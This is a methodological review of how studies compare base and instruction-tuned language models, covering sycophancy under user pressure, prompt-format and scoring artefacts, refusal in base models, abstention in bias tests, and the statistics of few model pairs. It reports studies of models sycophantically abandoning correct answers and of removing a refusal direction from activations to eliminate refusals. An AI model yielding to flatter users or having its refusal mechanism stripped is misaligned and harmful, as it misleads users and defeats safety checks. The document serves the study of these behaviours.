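Most models yielded before post-training began, and the median absolute change in score from base to final model was 0.11. In Olmo 3 7B, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 during pretraining, within 2,000 steps of when the developers added data that contained instructions. Someone comparing only the released pair would attribute this jump to the base model, although instruction data probably caused it. In Apertus 8B, the score stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

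Huang and Cai also used a set of factual claims to compare three models that different developers had trained from the same Llama 3.1 base:

| Size | Base | Meta's instruct model | Tülu 3 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

All three recipes increased yielding at 8 billion parameters and reduced it at 70 billion. With chat templates instead of plain speaker labels, the directions were the same except that Hermes 3 70B yielded slightly more than its base. These results support De Marez and colleagues' finding that tuning tends to help larger models more, and they fit the other results for Llama 8B. But the base models started at different levels, and the small one had little room to improve.

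Average scores also don't show which questions a model gives in on. In the peanut story, disagreement raised Hermes 3 8B's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's model, which has the same base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

To find out when these patterns form, Huang and Cai used each checkpoint's responses to predict on which questions pressure would move the final model most. They first accounted for verdicts that changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while the best of the other models from the same base removed only 19%. Base models typically removed very little. A base model can therefore shift as much under pressure as its instruct version but on different questions, and comparing the pair's averages would show no change.

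### Where the three studies agree

None of the three studies found that preference optimisation always increases sycophancy. In Tülu 3, Yang and colleagues found that SFT and DPO each reduced sycophancy under objections. Yao and colleagues also found that DPO reduced it, but they found that SFT increased it.

The base models' high rate in one study and low rate in the other may reflect the prompts more than the models. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user argued for a particular wrong answer. In half of the cases, the user did so before the question, which tests deference rather than giving in. After an objection, the base model's prompt also ended with "Revised Answer:", which invites a new answer. In Yao and colleagues' test, the user only expressed doubt.

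Base models yielded more in Huang and Cai's study than in Yao and colleagues' study, perhaps because Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict. A model may abandon a verdict more easily if it would not have chosen it. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had chosen itself.

### The order of the stages

Because the stages come in a fixed order, the effect of each one depends on those before it. If sycophancy falls during DPO, this shows what DPO did to one particular SFT model. The same preference data might affect the base model differently. Jang and colleagues likewise note that the OLMo 2 checkpoints show where the damage built up, not how much each method would cause alone. Each checkpoint also usually comes from a single training run, so chance can affect every step.

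Some Olmo 3 models partly avoid this problem because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Huang and Cai found that using the base model's responses to predict which questions moved these models removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error, compared with less than 10% for the usual Olmo 3 7B models. This suggests that SFT and DPO changed the pattern more than reinforcement learning did, although the direct runs may have changed the model less overall.

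Few developers release intermediate checkpoints, and the open pipelines may not be typical. Outside researchers cannot follow the decimal error through the stages of Gemma's or Llama's post-training. But weight interpolation needs only the base and instruct models, so anyone could test whether the error disappears gradually between the two Gemma models or only close to the instruct model.

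## How prompts and scoring can create or hide a difference

When Jang and colleagues tested random choice in Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of the apparent harm from tuning came from the prompt rather than the weights. In other comparisons, the prompt or scoring method matters much more and can change whether tuning appears to repair a failure or worsen it.

### One prompt or two?

If both models in a pair get the same prompt, its format will be unnatural for one of them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in a chat template. Plain text may put instruct models at a disadvantage, so *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, tested its 21 instruct models a second time with the questions in their own templates.

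Researchers can instead give each model its own format, but then the two models differ in both weights and prompt, and either could explain a difference in their failure rates. On Sandoval's decimal question, changing only the format raised one Llama model's error rate from 0% to 100%.

The best solution is to test both models in both formats, which gives four failure rates. These numbers are invented:

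| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 10% |
| Instruct | 40% | 10% |

Someone who tested each model only in its own format would compare 40% with 10% and report a repair of 30 points. But the two models fail equally often in plain text and equally often in the template, so tuning changed nothing. The whole improvement comes from the format. In general:

own-format difference = (instruct in plain text − base in plain text) + (instruct in template − instruct in plain text)

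The first bracket is the effect of the weights and the second is the effect of the format. Here they are 0 and −30.

This sum doesn't use the base model's result in the chat template, but that result still matters. Suppose the base model had failed 40% of the time in the template too. The two brackets wouldn't change, but the template would now help only the tuned model. Tuning would have taught the model to avoid the error in conversations, which is a real repair for anyone who uses it as an assistant. If the base model writes gibberish in the template, a plain dialogue labeled "User:" and "Assistant:" is a reasonable substitute.

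### What happens when researchers vary the format

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured three of the four rates for eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, for example by asking what it feels like to be them. Another model checked each answer for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and for claims of experience such as "I feel".

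| Model and format | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Disclaimers rose by 41 points between the first row and the last, of which 24 came from the weights and 17 from the template. Tuning nearly tripled claims of experience in plain text, but they fell from 5.5% to 1% when each model was prompted in its own format. If such claims count as a failure, tuning either worsened or repaired it in the same eight pairs, depending on the prompt format. The results for these claims come from only ten prompts, though each model answered each one ten times. Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so it is unclear whether the template would have suppressed the claims in them as well.

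In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made the full four-way comparison with 120 pairs. They tested how well models predict people's decisions in multi-round games, such as whether a player accepts an offer in a negotiation. The better model in each pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with the players' decisions.

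| Formats | Wins for base models per instruct win |
|---|---|
| Each model in its own format | 9.7 |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 |
| Both in the chat template | 5.3 |

The base models won clearly every time, even in a template they had not been trained on, so the format did not create their advantage. But the format did inflate that advantage, since the ratio was nearly twice as high when each model had its own format. The three ratios may not cover exactly the same pairs, however. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid answers, and that share depends on the format.

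In both this study and *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), the direction of an effect was more stable than its size. The latter paper retested Qwen2.5 pairs in the chat format. Tuning helped at every model size, as it had in plain text, but two instruct models had much larger margins in the chat format.

### A lead of 33 points that disappeared

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. One test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Each model made 20 attempts at each problem and got credit if any of them was right.

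| Pair | No examples, base → instruct | Eight examples, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% → 84.8% | 83.3% → 85.8% |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% → 72.0% | 93.3% → 90.1% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% → 61.9% | 73.9% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% → 67.9% | 93.0% → 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% → 67.0% | 96.2% → 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% → 58.2% | 95.4% → 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% → 69.9% | 97.1% → 95.8% |
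| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% → 67.6% | 97.9% → 95.8% |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points. With eight examples, the base and instruct models each led in four pairs, and no base model led by more than 3.86 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that the instruct models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on their own reasoning.

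But the base and instruct models did not take the same test:

| Part of the test | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 attempts | One from each of the 20 most probable first tokens | 20 random samples at temperature 0.05 |
| Form of the answer | Free text | A data record with fields for the reasoning and the answer |
| Finding the answer | A small language model extracts it | A program reads the answer field |

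The base models' attempts all began differently. The instruct models' attempts were probably almost identical, because a temperature of 0.05 raises every ratio between token probabilities to the 20th power. A token half as probable as the most probable token becomes about a million times less probable than it. This greatly affects the score when one correct attempt is enough. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 10% chance if all 20 attempts are identical.

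For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used a method from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). Base models tend to answer a question immediately, but starting the reply with a less likely first token can lead them to work through the problem. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM-2 Large gave the highest probability to the wrong answer, "odd". When its reply began with "1964", it continued correctly with "an even year".

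Wang and Zhou generated ten such replies per question and used the model's confidence in each answer to choose between them. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the Mistral-7B base model from 9.9% to 25.1%, and that of the PaLM-2 Large base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruct version. Changing the decoding method can therefore remove most of the gap between a base model and its instruct version. The method also improved instruct models, so using it only on base models gives them an advantage. Munjal and colleagues were even more generous, because their models didn't have to choose the right attempt. They leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

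But the sampling can't explain the whole gap, because the instruct version of Kimi-K2 solved 95.8% of the problems with the same sampling settings once it had examples. Its score without examples also probably isn't a good measure of its arithmetic, since the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 17 points higher with less than a thousandth of the parameters. Some of the large models may have solved the problems but put the answer where the scoring program didn't find it, and the examples may have shown them the expected format. The result is good evidence that the set-up matters, but it does little to show that tuning damaged the models' mathematical ability.

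The choice of grading program had a similar effect on Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The Qwen3-14B base model led its instruct version by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi-K2, the base model scored higher under one program and the instruct version under the other, though only by fractions of a point. Munjal and colleagues checked answers by hand and found that one program had rejected a correct "1/4" because the model used a different command to typeset the fraction. Both programs had rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)".

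### Knowing an answer and delivering it

Besides the main experiments, which compared the middle layers of different model families, Deng measured how much the method of reading a model's answer matters. The test had 96 items, each a pair of short scenes with the same two options but opposite correct answers. In one version, the models wrote freely and a program looked for the letter A or B. In another, Deng computed the probability of each whole answer phrase, so the models did not have to write anything.

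| Readout | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, letter extracted | 54.2% | 68.8% |
| Probability of whole phrases | 85.4% | 71.9% |

Qwen was ahead by about 15 points with the first readout, and Llama was ahead by about 14 with the second. Deng does not say outright whether these are base or instruct models, but remarks elsewhere in the paper imply that they are base. If tuning only taught Llama to write the right letter, a free-text test could show a repair of up to 31 points and a phrase test would show none.

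Some of Llama's gain may come from an easier test. To cancel out the effect of phrase length, Deng measured how a model's preference between the phrases changed from one scene to the other. A model can pass this test if its preference moves in the right direction, even if it favours the same phrase after both scenes. If it had to choose a phrase for each scene, it would get one wrong.

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to work out the answer, match it to an option, recall that option's letter and write the letter where the scoring program will look for it. Pretraining rarely rewards the last step, whereas instruct models have been trained on it many times.

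The end of a prompt can greatly affect whether a base model gives a valid answer. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening of a data record, so that the next token almost had to be a decision. Base models then assigned about 90% of their probability to valid answers, compared with less than 10% when the endings were looser.

In the five-family sycophancy study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B had 1,351 usable questions when prompts included an argument for a wrong answer, but the base version had only 41. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) could not complete a planned comparison of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B because only the instruct version reliably wrote its reasoning in numbered steps, which the rest of the experiment required.

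A score based on phrase probabilities reduces this problem but doesn't replace a free-text test, because people use what a model writes. If the instruct model improves only in free text, tuning has probably taught it to write the answer that the base model already ranked as most probable. Improvement on both tests is better evidence that tuning changed which answer ranks highest.

### Refusals in base models

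*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. The study tested one base and chat pair from each of three model families on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

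No single prompt format worked for all three base models. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until Kissane and colleagues replaced the role label "model" with "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 7B, they removed the opening instruction normally given to the chat version, because that instruction describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have given the base model too much help.

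A follow-up test in the discussion below the post showed how much such an instruction can matter. Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". With the instruction about a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them. Compared with a tuned model that refused 90%, the base model would look far less cautious with the first prompt and slightly more cautious with the second.

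The scoring also affects these rates. Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses refusals that are worded differently, which are probably more common in base models. It can also count signs of confusion as caution. Many of Pythia's refusals, and some of LLaMA 1's, were statements that the model did not understand the request or could not carry it out.

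Experiments on the models' activations give better evidence that refusal begins before post-training. Kissane and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this difference to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, even when the difference came from the chat model. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in these two families. Removing it did not have this effect in the LLaMA 1 base model, so tuning may have changed more there.

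### When declining to answer looks like a repair

A model that declines to answer cannot give a wrong answer, so its error rate may fall even if its preferences stay the same. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) studied this in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, using tests of social stereotypes. One of the tests, BBQ, includes questions without enough information to answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman take a mathematics test, and the question is who did badly. The options are the man, the woman and "unknown", which is correct.

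The usual score for these questions combines two things:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

score = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × lean

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Opposite | Lean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
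| Base | 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Instruct | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The score fell by 80% because tuning made the model decline to answer more often. When the instruct model does name somebody, its answers favour the stereotype more strongly than the base model's do.

The score can also hide a change. On 73% of the 2,836 ambiguous gender questions, the Gemma 2 9B base model named a person and its instruct version answered "unknown". But the base model's guesses went almost equally in both directions, so its score was only 0.04, and an audit based on that score would have found little to repair.

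More abstention doesn't guarantee a better score either. Llama 3.2 3B declined much more often after tuning, but its average score worsened from 0.12 to 0.16 because tuning removed more of its answers against the stereotype than in favour of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lean itself fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which declining alone would not produce.

Jeong and colleagues also used a test called UnQover, which offers two people and no "unknown" option. Stereotyped preferences returned in tuned models, especially small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Answering "unknown" on BBQ's ambiguous questions is still an improvement, because it is the correct answer, but it is an error when the text gives the answer. Wherever a model can decline to answer, comparisons of base and instruct pairs should report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

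### Is the base model really a base?

Even with the right prompts and scoring, a comparison can mislead if the "base" model has already had some of the training being tested. According to readers of Kissane and colleagues' post, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 lists "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in the pretraining mix, along with synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Alibaba also used synthetic text from earlier models for Qwen2.5. The readers also pointed to Google's report on Gemma 2, which describes filtering the pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". This could make refusals more likely by removing examples of compliance.

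Base models can also pick up assistant-like habits without such data. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, although Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The model may have learned to refuse from ordinary text, such as stories and dialogues in which assistants refuse to do harmful things.

Instruction-like text in pretraining usually makes the measured effect of tuning too small, because part of the change has already happened in the base model. For example, yielding jumped during Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. If a developer publishes pretraining checkpoints, researchers can avoid this problem by starting from one saved before the instruction data was introduced.

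An instruct model might not descend from the released base model, though no developer's report seems to describe such a case. The known mismatches come from how researchers choose their pairs. Kissane and colleagues compared LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna, which another group had fine-tuned from it, and Hong and colleagues paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3.3 instruct model. Plečko and colleagues note that Phi-4 has no pair because its developer withheld the base model over safety concerns. The two models in a pair could also be identical, so Shapira and colleagues had a rule excluding pairs with the same weights.

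Researchers can check part of a model's ancestry. İrsoy and colleagues' mixtures of base and instruct weights worked well, which would be very unlikely if the two sets of weights were unrelated. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a method for detecting related models from their responses alone, and the method was 1% to 3% more accurate when the instruct models received plain text instead of their chat templates. Either approach can show that two models are related, but only the developer can confirm that post-training began from the exact checkpoint it released.

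## How much a few model pairs can show

With a fair prompt and a sound scoring rule, a researcher can find out what tuning did to the models in a test. How far the finding extends to other models depends on how many pairs the test had, how closely they are related and why the researcher chose them. A rise in an error rate could support any of three claims:

| Claim | What a second researcher would need to check it |
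|---|---|
| Tuning raised this error in Llama-3.1-8B | The same two models and new questions |
| Meta's recipe raises this error | New training runs of that recipe on several base models |
| Instruction tuning, in the loose sense, raises this error | Pairs from many developers |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question, so that the conclusion rests on the sample of questions rather than the small number of models. This is good advice for the first claim, but the conclusion then applies only to the models tested.

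Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes describing one model from making a claim about models in general. A general claim needs a population of models that it applies to, and Trott points out that nobody has clear principles for what would make a sample of language models representative.

### More questions or more pairs?

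The error in an estimate of tuning's average effect has two sources, because pairs differ from each other and questions differ within each pair. In simplified form:

variance of the average effect = V₁ / pairs + V₂ / (pairs × questions)

V₁ is the variance of the true effect from pair to pair, and V₂ is the variance from question to question. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between pairs and 50 points between questions, which is roughly what happens if tuning changes a quarter of the outcomes. The 95% margins of error are then:

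| Test | Average effect in these pairs | Average effect in pairs generally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, 100 questions | ±5.7 points | ±39 points |
| 3 pairs, 10,000 questions | ±0.6 points | ±37 points |
| 12 pairs, 100 questions | ±2.8 points | ±10 points |

Using a hundred times as many questions would make the first margin ten times smaller but would hardly change the second. The margins for three pairs are so wide partly because so few pairs give a poor estimate of how much pairs vary. Each margin is therefore 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual 2 or so.

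Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, does a similar calculation with simulated data in which three language models rate 120 written requests, using four prompts and five runs of each. Median agreement among the five runs was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once Kishore counted differences between models and prompts as error. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, while using one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

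Kishore's estimate of how much the models differed in severity came from three models, so its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 4.14, a 200-fold range. A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by limiting the conclusions to those three models.

### What three agreeing pairs prove

The sign test counts how many pairs got worse and how many improved, ignoring the size of each change. If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower an error rate, three independent pairs would all get worse with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. They would all improve with the same probability, so three changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

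A related calculation gives the smallest share of pairs that could plausibly be getting worse. If the true share is q, then n pairs all get worse with probability qⁿ. The lower limit at 95% one-sided confidence is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

| Pairs, all worse | Two-sided p-value | Lower limit on the share that get worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
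| 3 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 61% |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 78% |

If tuning makes a failure worse in all three pairs tested, the result is still compatible with tuning making it worse in only 37% of pairs. A p-value below 0.05 requires six agreeing pairs, or nine pairs if one disagrees. Showing that the failure gets worse in at least 95% of pairs would require 59 agreeing pairs with no exceptions.

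All three pairs in the main comparison by Jang and colleagues became worse at random choice. Adding OLMo 2, the fourth family they tested, raises the lower limit from 37% to 47%. The sign test is cautious because it ignores the size of the changes. A t-test on the three rises in distance (0.15, 0.26 and 0.34) gives a p-value of about 0.045 and a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.49 for the average rise. However, the t-test assumes that the effects follow a bell curve across pairs, and three values are too few to confirm this.

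### Why a thousand identical runs count once

Sandoval reported a 95% interval of 99.7% to 100% for a repair that worked in 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0. That interval treats the runs as 1,000 independent samples. But decoding at temperature 0 is greedy, so the first run determines the other 999. The sample size is therefore 1, and the lower limit is 5%.

Most repeated measurements are neither identical nor fully independent. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a correction for such cases, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

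effective sample = answers / (1 + ρ × (answers per question − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 1,000 answers to one question, the effective sample size is 1 if ρ is 1, about 2 if ρ is 0.5 and about 10 if ρ is 0.1. A researcher with only one question cannot estimate ρ. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every generated text as independent would have made one sample look more than 100 times as large as it was.

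Questions in a test can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for these related questions tripled the standard error for one of Anthropic's models, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

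Repeated runs at a higher temperature help measure how often a model fails on a given question. In an example by Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### One result with two margins of error

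In the 56-model study of sycophancy, instruction tuning cut the flip rate by seven points. This estimate comes from 28,704 comparisons, but they cover only 87 distinct questions and 23 model pairs.

De Marez and colleagues calculated the margin of error by clustered resampling. They repeatedly drew 87 questions at random, with replacement, from their original 87, keeping all of each question's comparisons (about 330 on average), and recalculated the benefit for each draw. The middle 95% of the results ran from 5.2 to 8.9 points. The benefit therefore holds for these 23 pairs, even on new questions of the same kind.

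Resampling the 23 pairs in the same way tests whether the benefit would hold for a different set of models. It might not, because tuning harmed some small models and helped most large ones, so the average depends on how many of each are drawn. Some narrower results held up under resampling of both questions and pairs, including the benefit when the user merely stated a belief.

The instruct model had the lower worst-case flip rate in 17 of the 23 pairs. A sign test on this count gives a p-value of about 0.035, which is too low because the test treats the pairs as independent. The count looks stronger than the uncertain seven-point average because it gives every pair the same weight, however large its change. In the average, a few small models that tuning harmed badly can cancel many modest gains.

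Resampling becomes unreliable with few groups to draw from. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, and with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

### A mixed model with family effects

A mixed model estimates several sources of variation together. For comparing pairs, it could take this form:

log-odds of a wrong answer = overall level + question + family + pair + tuned × (average effect + family's own effect + pair's own effect)

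"Tuned" is 0 for a base model and 1 for an instruct model. The question term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The first family and pair terms account for some models making more errors than others before tuning. The terms in brackets describe what tuning changes. If the average effect is +10 percentage points and Gemma's own effect is −30, tuning repairs the error in Gemma and makes it worse in a typical family.

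The statistical model treats each family's effect as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve means the next family could easily show the opposite effect. The model moves the estimate for a family with little data towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. *DEPART* (2026) uses this approach with seven language models, 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks, since a separate estimate for every combination would be unstable. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has separate terms for family, model, language and question template, among others.

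To support a general claim, a regression must let the effect of tuning differ by family. De Marez and colleagues' regression gives each of six families its own overall level but assumes that size and tuning interact in the same way in all six. It describes the average pattern well enough, but it can't show how much a seventh family might differ from it.

A mixed-effects model can't make up for having few model families. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its six models as a sample from a wider population, but reports that with so few, its estimate of how much models vary is very imprecise.

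### How model pairs are related

The 23 pairs in the sycophancy study come from six families, and models of different sizes within a family usually share much of their data and recipe. If the effects of tuning within a family have a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula reduces the 23 pairs to the equivalent of about nine or ten independent ones. If all the sizes in a family always changed together, the 23 pairs would be equivalent to only six independent ones.

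Families are related to each other too, because some developers train on other models' outputs, as with Olmo 3, or reuse another recipe's data, as with SmolLM3. Models released under different developers' names can even share a base. For example, Cisco built Antares 1B by fine-tuning IBM's Granite 4.0, according to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026).

Several large studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 points to the rate, as did sharing an architecture.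 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Tuning may make this dependence stronger. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In a preliminary analysis, this trend was stronger among instruct models than among base models.

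In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models would fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compressed together than apart, adjusting for length and the characters used. Models with more similar texts also shared more wrong answers on all ten groups of unrelated tests, though the average correlation was modest, at about 0.2. Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together.

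These studies measured shared errors, but the sign test requires the changes from base to instruct to be independent. Two instruct models could make the same mistakes after changing in opposite directions if their base models were different enough. Still, if several developers train on the same instruction data, agreement between their pairs may be evidence about that data more than about instruction tuning in general. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of models from their outputs. Researchers could use such a tree to decide which pairs to group.

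### Failures that someone went looking for

People mostly use instruct models, so they notice failures there first. A researcher who then tests the base model is comparing it with an instruct model that was chosen because it failed.

Suppose 20 instruct models all have a true error rate of 50%, and a researcher gives each of them 20 questions. The worst will get about 70% wrong by chance. If its base model also has a true error rate of 50%, it will probably get about half of the questions wrong, and tuning will seem to have raised the error rate by 20 points. The difference should disappear on fresh questions, but repeating the same questions at temperature 0 would reproduce it.

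Sandoval chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for close study because it showed the decimal error most severely. That is sensible when looking for a mechanism, but it makes the model poor evidence of how common or severe the error is in other models. The choice of questions can also exaggerate repair. If a researcher keeps only questions that the base model gets wrong, the instruct model cannot do worse on them and will probably do better.

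Apparent reversals between families are easy to find by chance. Even if tuning has no effect in either of two families, random variation will move their error rates in opposite directions about half the time. Someone who tests 20 failures would then expect about ten apparent reversals, and the largest would be the most interesting to publish. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that researchers studying models can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers, whereas the cost of collecting data limits such exploration in studies of people.

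Researchers can largely avoid the problem by using one set of questions to find a failure and a new set to measure it. Publishing the results for every failure and every model pair would show readers how many comparisons the researchers made before finding a striking result.

### Which pairs exist in 2026

Even a large set of pairs can be misleading if model sizes differ between families. In the 56-model study, the only Llama pairs are small, so a difference between Llama and the other families could be due to size. A regression cannot separate the effects of family and size without data on larger Llama models.

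Release date is also hard to separate from model family. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without weights, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026), so it can't be used in an open-weight comparison. Comparing Llama 3.1, from 2024, with a Gemma 4 model from 2026 would mix differences between the two developers with two years of changes in methods across the field. Separating the recipe from the family is even harder and requires retraining.

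Some leading developers still publish both base and instruct versions of their models. Google DeepMind's documentation lists pretrained and instruct versions of Gemma 4 31B, and DeepSeek offers a base version of its 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only", but the overview on the same page gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". A user has asked the team which is correct.

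The European Open Source AI Index records whether developers release base weights and training data, and covers Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and the Swiss model Apertus. The newsletter Interconnects counts about 20 Chinese laboratories that release high-quality open models and about as many in the United States. This suggests a ceiling of a little over 40 independent developers, or fewer if some keep their base models private.

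Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI have access to the weights of the proprietary models they sell, so outsiders cannot compare base and instruct versions of those models. Claims about instruction tuning in general are therefore based on models from developers who publish their base models. These developers' tuning recipes may differ from those behind the most widely used assistants.

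### What a small study can prove

A single model pair can refute a universal claim. If instruction tuning reliably worsens an error left over from pretraining in one pair, then it doesn't always repair such errors, no matter how many other pairs are tested or how closely related they are. A small study can show this well because, with few models to test, researchers can ask each one hundreds of questions in several formats and examine individual answers closely.

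One model pair can refute the claim that instruction tuning never makes a failure worse, but only if the result for that pair is reliable. Llama's five-point rise in Sandoval's table isn't reliable enough. The much larger rise in Qwen's distance on the random-choice test is, though it doesn't refute the weaker claim that instruction tuning rarely makes a failure worse.

A few models can also support a wider conclusion when there is a good reason to expect the same cause elsewhere. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, a simple operation that should help any model predict text. In nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, these heads appeared after roughly the same amount of training, about 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. Knowing what the heads are for made it possible to predict which finding would carry over to other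 models. An explanation of why tuning causes a failure could allow similar predictions for base and instruct pairs, if researchers state in advance which other models should have the failure.

### A minimal design

A study needs enough families to support a general claim about instruction tuning even when some of them disagree. Twelve is a reasonable minimum, because agreement in ten of twelve gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039. A study of this size has an 89% chance of reaching that result if a failure really gets worse in 90% of families, but only a 56% chance if it gets worse in 80%.

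| Part of the design | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 12, with separately pretrained bases and as little shared instruction data as possible | Allows two exceptions |
| Sizes | 2 per family, one below 4 billion parameters and one between 7 and 14 billion | Separates family from size |
| Release dates | All within about a year | Limits changes in methods over time |
| Questions | 400 new ones, written without looking at the tested models' answers | Gives a margin of about 5 points for each pair |
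| Wordings | 6, spread evenly over the questions | Prevents one phrase from deciding the result |
| Formats | 2, plain text and chat template, for both models | Separates weights from format |
| Training seeds | 3 for one public recipe on each of 4 bases | Shows how much a pair difference varies by chance |

The released pairs need 38,400 answers and the 12 retrained models another 9,600. These 48,000 answers are about a third of the 147,000 observations in the 56-model study, so most of the extra work is in the retraining. Where possible, the researcher should record the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

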